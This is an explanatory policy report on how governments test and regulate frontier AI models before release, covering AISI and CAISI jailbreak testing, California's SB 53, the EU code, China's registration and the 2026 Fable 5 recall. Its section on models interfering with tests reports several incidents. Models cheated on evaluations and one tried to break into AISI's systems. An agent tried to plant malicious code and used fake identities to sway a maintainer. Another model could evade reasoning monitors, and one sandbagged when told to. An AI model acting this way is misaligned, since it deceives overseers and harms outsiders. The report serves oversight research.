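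The time available for testing varies. AISI started work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025, about two months before the first of two launches the safeguards would protect. The teams met roughly once a week. Other tests have been much more rushed. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, provides for voluntary access to certain models for up to 30 days before selected partners receive them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

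A developer can also decline to give government testers a model before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although Anthropic had given government researchers several versions of earlier systems. AISI can still find faults in a model after launch, but too late for the developer to fix them before anyone is exposed.

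Testers don't need an agreement to examine a model that anyone can download. In July 2026, AISI reported that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing a closed model before release can therefore give a government some months' warning of capabilities that anyone will soon be able to download.

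### What they found in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a remote computer. Government testers found faults in it before and after the launch.

The testing before launch concerned biological weapons. OpenAI gave AISI and CAISI prototypes and a set of dangerous questions, and the testers looked for universal jailbreaks. They began with an older model, o3, and an earlier version of the safeguards. Over four rounds, they found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI reported in the system card that it had patched all seven and would send the testers the updated system for further testing.

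CAISI then examined the security of the released product. It found two new vulnerabilities that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after further analysis it built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

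CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and used it to learn how the system worked, but found these flaws only after launch. OpenAI dates the collaboration to July, so users were probably exposed for no more than two weeks.

AISI continued its work on biological safeguards until OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August, producing more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described gaps in the product's settings that let harmful material through without moderation. By the end, AISI's testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and while developing it they set off many warnings that would probably have got an ordinary attacker banned.

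AISI and CAISI also tested several versions of the classifiers protecting Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic changed the system's design in response, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. In its biosecurity work with the two companies, AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities.

These are good results, though most of the public detail comes from the companies being tested. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does the same. The institutes would probably lose some access if they published everything they found, and a full description of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. But an outsider can't tell from these accounts whether a developer decided not to fix some of the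 problems the institutes found.

### Stronger safeguards that still fail

In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, AISI wrote that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. They had become harder to find, at least for biology. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours to break the second, which required a new attack. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

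The improvement was uneven. Basic jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and a model that resisted biological requests was often much easier to break on other subjects. More capable models weren't reliably safer either. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI concluded that the main factor was how much effort a company had put into its defences.

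The safeguards on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in summer 2026, were weaker on cybersecurity. AISI tested them in several rounds, and OpenAI made improvements after each one. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some worked for long tasks in which the model looked for software flaws and wrote code to exploit them. The jailbreaks also appeared to leave the model's abilities intact, whereas a clumsy jailbreak can make a model worse at the task.

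OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each reported jailbreak by launch. AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

This result is more striking given the earlier testing described in the system card. OpenAI had used over 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for jailbreaks. The best jailbreak it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI's testing contractors had also spent more than a month on the model, and the company had dealt with all their findings. These results were reassuring about the attacks already found, but AISI's experts then found others.

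Unlike criminals, they could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the monitor's reasoning, and they saw immediately whether a classifier had flagged an attempt. An outsider would have to guess at these things and might be banned in the process. OpenAI's monitor was also weaker on cybersecurity than on biology. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, it caught 81% of the high-risk cybersecurity conversations and 95% of the high-risk biology ones.

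As with banned accounts, a count of fixed jailbreaks doesn't show how many are left. Two independent teams could make a rough estimate by comparing the jailbreaks they found. Suppose one finds 12 and the other finds 10, with four on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's jailbreaks. If it also found about a third of all the jailbreaks that exist, there are about 30 in total, including about 12 that neither team has found. The real number would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. If AISI and a developer's contractors compared their lists in this way, the developer's system card could include an estimate of how many jailbreaks remain, as well as a statement that the reported ones were fixed.

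A regulator could not sensibly require a model to have no jailbreaks, since AISI has yet to test a system that meets that standard. It could instead set a minimum time that an expert needs to find one. Safes are rated in a similar way, and a common American rating certifies that a door withstood 30 minutes of attack with tools. By that measure, seven hours to find a biology jailbreak is a respectable result, but "within hours" is less respectable for a model that can write exploits. AISI had no such standard to apply to GPT-5.6, and no authority to enforce one.

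### When the model interferes with the test

Government testers also have to deal with models that cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, was the most likely to search the internet for solutions. Another model got a task that was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI thought the attempt might have worked against weaker security.

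A more serious case became public in August. AISI had given AI agents a fictional hacking scenario and access to the real internet, with the filters against cyber misuse switched off. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's agent took 17 of them and OpenAI's took two, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance news site.

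In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to persuade a person to approve it. AISI found no real-world harm. Testers remove safeguards to learn what a model can do without them, but doing so here also put people outside the test at risk. AISI has since made its testing environment more secure, and said in October that some of the work remained.

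AISI ran short of time in the next large test, which examined whether monitors could keep track of what OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was doing. OpenAI had rated the model as Critical for cybersecurity. Developers monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This works less well if the model can solve hard problems without writing anything down, or can control what its written reasoning reveals.

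| AISI's measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| How often it followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning | 48% | 93% |

The minutes are how long a person takes to solve the problems. OpenAI's system card includes AISI's conclusion that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. AISI added that the maths result might be too high, because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Astra's control over its reasoning also weakened considerably over longer stretches.

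AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors. It had limited time and couldn't complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent, which would have been the most informative for a model that people use to carry out tasks. On 28 September, about four weeks after Astra's release, AISI published a separate set of simulations in which Astra attempted unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. AISI had no power to delay the release, so it could only list what it had not finished. A body with that power could have asked for a few more weeks.

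Some evidence also suggests that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous subjects and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading its reasoning caught under 11% of the questions it got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment doesn't show that Astra would sandbag without being told to, but OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried. For a government institute with only a few weeks to test and less access than OpenAI, a low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it was a year earlier.

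### California's public reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sets stricter rules for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report describes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The published version leaves out sensitive details.

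Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report it within 24 hours and can send the report to another suitable authority.

The law doesn't require the state to approve a company's report, and it gives officials no right to test the model or to stop a launch because the report is worrying. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a company fails to publish, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. That is a small sum for a company that sells model access to hundreds of millions of people, though few companies would welcome a public lawsuit over a false safety claim.

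The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, through means such as a weapon of mass destruction, an autonomous cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. This excludes most of the consumer faults in this history, including a missing crisis banner and a chatbot that flatters people with eating disorders, even if it does so to thousands of them in separate conversations.

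The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a long review of the law in November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way of gathering evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose enough for government bodies to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

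The review supports this approach but regards the law as a first step. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The writers also want the state to improve its ability to evaluate models and to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They know the subject well and have ties to several sides of it. One writer now works for the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

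Concern about incident reporting is justified. Under SB 53, a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model only if it results in death or injury. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer might not have to report an agent that tried and failed to plant malicious code in a stranger's project.

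For now, the arrangement relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. Whistleblowers have legal protection, and a journalist or researcher can compare a company's report with its conduct. But a state official who doubts a test result in a transparency report can't ask for the model and rerun the test.

### The European Union's model reports

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models and places extra duties on developers of those that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The notice can be due well before launch, while the model is still in training.

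A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Under the code, a developer writes a Safety and Security Model Report before putting a model on the European market. The report describes the model and how the developer tested it, and includes random samples of the model's output from the evaluations. It must also explain why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would change that judgement. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

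The report goes to the Commission's AI Office, largely without redactions, and the public may get a summary. Reporting to the office has an advantage over California's system, because a company can tell a regulator about a weakness that it couldn't safely describe on its website.

The AI Office normally gets the report by the time the model goes on sale, so it has no guaranteed period to read it before release. If the office believes a developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 working days for the full one. Over a three-week wait, a product with 500 million users would accumulate 10.5 billion person-days of exposure.

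The developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to launch, but the Commission can act afterwards. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A regulator that can recall a model may also have some influence before launch, because a developer would rather answer difficult questions in private than withdraw a product a month later. This influence depends on the AI Office having enough skilled staff to ask those questions before launch.

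### China's registration

China requires permission before a consumer launch. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since 15 August 2023, a company that offers the public a service able to influence public opinion or "mobilise society" must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, this covers general chatbots. The procedure is officially a filing rather than a licence, but companies must complete it before launch.

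The company first applies to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It submits a security assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and the questions it used for testing. Officials can also question the model themselves. The local office passes the application to the national regulator, which publishes a list of the services that have completed the process. An app that uses a registered model goes through a simpler procedure with the local office.

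Baidu's Ernie Bot was an early case. Baidu introduced it to invited users and business customers in March 2023 and opened it to everyone more than five months later, on 31 August, after it had cleared the new process.

The Measures exempt companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank can build an assistant for its own staff without registering it, and a laboratory can train a frontier model and use it for research. The check therefore applies when a model becomes a consumer product, which is where American developers have the most freedom. The requirement would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox in 2026.

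A technical standard from February 2024 sets out what companies have to test. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version has numerical pass marks:

| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
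| Questions the service should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test sensibly checks that the chatbot answers ordinary questions about subjects such as Chinese history and government. Without it, a nervous company could pass the other tests by making its chatbot refuse anything on those subjects. AISI and CAISI have no equivalent pass marks, but a service can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass the standard.

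By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered nationally. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025 and has grown since. The regulator lists only the services that passed, so readers cannot calculate a refusal rate. There is some evidence that companies do fail. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had not passed the first time and that the reason was unclear. The company asked its peers, made adjustments and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. Other companies may have given up before applying, and a count of refusals would not include them.

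Much of what the officials look for is political. The same newspaper reported that they put large batches of questions to each model, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. The 2024 standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group concerns "core socialist values" and includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, damaging the country's image, terrorism, violence and obscenity. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, the rights of individuals, and reliability in sensitive uses such as medical information.

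Some of these categories, such as medical accuracy, would protect users anywhere. Outside testers had to check ChatGPT Health's medical accuracy after its launch. But none of the 31 categories specifically tests whether a model can break into a network or help someone make a biological weapon. The standard mainly tests what a service says with its filters on, while AISI and CAISI often test what a model can do with its filters off. In China, a harmless model would fail if it answered honestly about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, while a model that politely declined to discuss them could pass even if it were very good at finding flaws in a hospital's software.

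China's system shows that a state can review hundreds of AI services before their public release without halting the industry. It is poor evidence that such a review makes frontier models safer, because the reviewers mainly examine other things. It also shows a danger in giving any government this power. Officials who can hold back a chatbot for helping with a cyberattack can use the same procedure to hold it back for criticising them, and an applicant refused without a clear reason can't tell which reason applied.

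## The American interventions of summer 2026

In June 2026, the American government set out a voluntary review for the most capable AI models. Ten days later, it forced Claude Fable 5 off the market, three days after the model's public release. Two weeks after that, it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which was released to the public 13 days later. The two cases show what changes when a government steps in before consumers have a model.

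### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, after Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview had alarmed officials about AI hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it and help choose the trusted partners who will get it early.

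The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to those partners. Press coverage often describes this as 30 days before public release (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*; S&P Global, 2026). But if the government takes 30 days and the partners then take another 30, the public waits 60 days. The order doesn't mention developers that release a model to the public without going through partners first.

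Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer only three days. The order has no procedure for a bad result, and under its closing section, it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Like California's law, it leaves out faults such as flattery, because it covers only hacking.

An earlier draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* calls the cut to 30 days the most significant change in the final version. A month is enough time to run a fixed set of hacking tests but short for red-teaming, as GPT-4's testers found.

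The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a new law or an existing statute authorising it, and that the order invokes no such statute.

### The recall of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, a week after the order. Mythos 5, the less restricted version, went only to trusted partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

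The government's view of the launch is less clear. A person close to Anthropic said officials had approved the launch, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) has a weaker version, also from Anthropic's side, in which the company notified officials several times and they did not object. Under a voluntary order, a lack of objection is easy to mistake for approval.

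Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing the new model that week, and its researchers found a way past the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the fullest account, reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models were a concern. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

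Amazon has said almost nothing publicly. A spokesperson said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

| Date (Eastern Time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| 11 June | Amazon tells the White House and the Treasury about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
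| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control letter |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the restriction covered, for example, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could block whole countries but could not reliably check each user's nationality at login. It therefore suspended both models for everyone, although the letter had not ordered a shutdown. Its other models stayed available.

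A complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose, as Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. But the letter threatened criminal penalties and took effect at once, so Anthropic would have taken a large risk by guessing which users were American.

### What the jailbreak could do

The government gave several reasons for acting. Lutnick's letter, which Reuters saw, cited the risk that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Unnamed officials instead emphasised the jailbreak and Anthropic's response to it. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they believed that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities, and that Anthropic had dismissed their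 concerns. A source close to Anthropic denied this, saying that the first call contained no details and that the company never refused to fix anything.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, was the most senior official to explain the decision in public. When a House committee questioned him, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risk of the model spreading. S&P Global reports that Kessler said assessment was CAISI's role and acknowledged that the decision had not gone through an interagency review, which the law does not require for this kind of letter.

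Anthropic published more technical detail than the government did. According to the Amazon report, Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code to demonstrate how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

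These results come from Anthropic alone, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests. One outside expert who had read the report, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that officials' reaction seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She had received the report from Anthropic, and she thought the researchers had used the model for ordinary defensive work. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, though most had presumably not seen the evidence.

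Anthropic's tests show that what Fable 5 produced in the report was not special, but they don't show that the jailbreak was harmless, because easy tasks don't distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. To show that it was harmless, someone would have to use it on hard targets that only a model like Mythos 5 can break into, and see whether the safeguards still held. Anthropic said the technique exposed none of the abilities needed for such targets, while officials believed it exposed all of them. Neither side appears to have published a test on hard targets.

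Another difficulty for the officials' case is that Kessler pointed to CAISI as the place where the government assesses models, yet Anthropic says CAISI's own researchers thought both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. These accounts are compatible if the government was mainly worried about something else. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 even launched. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when asked.

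The letter therefore seems to have dealt with two problems at once. Export controls are a reasonable way to decide which foreign companies get Mythos 5, since a licence depends on the recipient, but a poor way to deal with a jailbreak, which an American criminal can use as easily as a foreign spy. Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already bad. The administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

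### The repair and the severity scale

To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a stricter safety classifier with the government's involvement. By Anthropic's own measurement, the classifier blocks one specific technique more than 99% of the time. In a very small fraction of cases, the model may still give information that is too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more of users' harmless requests every day, and Anthropic published no figure for these extra blocks.

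Anthropic can't fully defend both its new classifier and its claim that the jailbreak was trivial. Requests that the classifier blocks still go to Opus 4.8, which found the same flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. If those tests captured everything the jailbreak could do, the classifier barely hinders attackers while annoying programmers. If the jailbreak could do more, the classifier is more useful, but the government also had a better reason to worry.

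The argument might have been shorter if the two sides had agreed on how to measure a jailbreak. The four draft scores from Anthropic and its partners would apply to the June finding as follows.

| Score | Low if | High if | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Common tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It speeds up even experts considerably | Low in Anthropic's tests |
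| Breadth | It works for a few narrow tasks | It works for many kinds of attack | Disputed |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | One or two tries are enough | No public measurement |
| Discoverability | It takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online | Probably rose with the publicity |

On this reading, the dispute is mostly about how broadly the technique works, which testers could have measured in a few days by trying it on a range of harder tasks. Starting those tests on 12 June would have been better than setting a 90-minute deadline.

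The draft still has no rule for combining the scores and no threshold at which a developer should withdraw a model. A recall decision also depends on factors the scores omit, including how many people have access and how long a repair will take. For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying protections immediately.

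Anthropic also opened a programme for researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 and began setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. These steps should help, but Amazon had told Anthropic first and the matter still reached the Treasury secretary. Companies would also need to agree on when a finding is serious enough to take to the government and which official should receive it.

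### GPT-5.6 and the 13-day preview

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day the government began letting partners back into Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, shared the "bad news" on X that the company was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes the post.

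Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies got access at first and that the government had approved them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) puts it more mildly, saying that the company had told the government who the participants were. The partners used the model through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so ChatGPT users did not get it.

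The request fits what an official had told Axios two weeks earlier, that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws, with about a third as much output. However, OpenAI did not rate it Critical for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack on its own.

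OpenAI said the preview would test whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could still do normal work. The twenty companies in the preview could tell it a good deal about normal work, since a security firm would notice within hours if the safeguards kept blocking its repairs, and would complain. They could tell it much less about misuse, because they had been chosen for being trustworthy and had little reason to attack the model. OpenAI left misuse testing to its red-teamers, who kept working during the preview.

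On 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release the GPT-5.6 models publicly on 9 July, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026). Axios wrote that the administration had cleared the company to proceed. The models became generally available as scheduled.

Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have published any findings from those 13 days. The GPT-5.6 system card describes jailbreaks found by the British institute's testers, but no public account seems to link a particular fault or repair to the preview companies. At general availability, OpenAI said that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, according to IT Brief UK. That figure compares Sol with older models, so it does not show whether the safeguards improved between 26 June and 9 July.

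The preview may still have been useful. Officials might have checked a repair that OpenAI could not safely describe, or satisfied themselves that nothing was wrong. But without even a count of the problems found and fixed, outsiders cannot judge whether the 13 days were too long, too short or unnecessary.

### Acting after release and before it

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after public release | Before public release |
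| Who had the model by then | The public, which Anthropic put at hundreds of millions of people | OpenAI and its testers |
| Means | Export controls | A request |
| Time without public access | 19 days | 13 days |
| Published reason | A risk of foreign military use, with few details | Further testing |
| Published findings | Anthropic's account of one jailbreak | None from the preview itself |

If 200 million people had access to Fable 5, a cautious reading of Anthropic's figure, they had about 700 million person-days of exposure before the suspension. The suspension then removed 3.8 billion person-days of access. Both numbers are upper limits, since many of these people would not have used the model every day, and those who lost it still had Anthropic's older models.

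Stepping in early was less disruptive. People who waited for GPT-5.6 kept using GPT-5.5, and no one had built a product on the new model. Companies that had already started working with Fable 5 lost access to it on a Friday night. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators warned that customers who fear sudden shutdowns will avoid American models for important work and may turn to Chinese ones. As evidence, they noted that a Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. Share prices move for many reasons, but a hospital or bank would sensibly ask what happens to its software if the government withdraws the model it depends on.

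Amazon found the jailbreak within about two days of Fable 5's public launch, after thousands of hours of testing by others. A public release lets more people examine a model, but Amazon didn't need one to find the jailbreak, because it was already a partner in Project Glasswing. If Anthropic had first given Fable 5 to Amazon and 20 similar companies for two weeks, it would probably have heard about the jailbreak before consumers had the model, and could have fixed it without a recall.

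Government testers had also seen Fable 5 before it launched. Their review did not settle whether the release was acceptable, because nobody had decided beforehand what result would delay it or who could order a delay. When Amazon's report arrived, officials had to make up the standard and the procedure in a day.

### The unpublished framework

The framework the order required was meant to provide such a procedure. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia met officials in Washington to discuss it. Forlini reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary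 rules" for such an important technology.

Reports differ on whether the large AI companies had seen the framework before the August meeting. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed and edited a draft in late July, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* says the large companies had yet to see the details. They may have seen a draft but not the final version. Either way, the companies it covers had a chance to influence the framework, but the hospitals, banks and consumers that depend on their models did not.

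There are reasons to keep part of it secret. A developer could train its model on a published set of hacking tests, and attackers could learn from the tests what the NSA considers difficult. Those reasons don't apply to deadlines, the name of the office that decides, or how a company can challenge a decision. The senators asked about all of these in their nine questions, which included how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and whether affected companies could submit technical evidence and appeal. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days.

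The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). It does not appear to have been published since.

The administration has meanwhile added another voluntary arrangement. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 3 December, the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of a nonbinding accord, apparently the same one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the companies have until the end of the month to hire outside safety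 auditors. If the companies let them publish, the auditors could give the public some of the information that the summer's reviews did not.

### Is it a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government has created a licensing system without a law. He says the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The order calls this voluntary, but developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion by the day of OpenAI's preview.

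Kessler's testimony supports them. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A voluntary request from an agency that has just used such a tool is hard to refuse. Still, one recall and one delayed launch are little evidence of a permanent system. OpenAI also said it agreed partly because this seemed the quickest way to a broad launch.

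The legal basis for those tools is uncertain. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter to Anthropic was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Export-control experts told Reuters that the rules do not cover remote access, which is how most people use a frontier model. The model stays on computers in the United States, and only the answers cross the border. Reddie adds that models with published weights have so far been free of these restrictions, since nobody can contain them once they are released. The government has therefore used its strongest power on the kind of model that a developer can most easily switch off. Anthropic complied within hours and the controls ended 18 days later, which left the legal question open.

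On the night of the recall, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The proposal is more than a complaint about the company's own treatment, because such a law would bind Anthropic too. But it would also bind competitors, most of which are less prepared than Anthropic to meet a demanding standard.

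OpenAI accepted the preview as a temporary step but said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. The point about defenders is good, though a preview can be designed to give them access first. OpenAI also said it wanted a repeatable process for future releases, which leaves room for predictable review.

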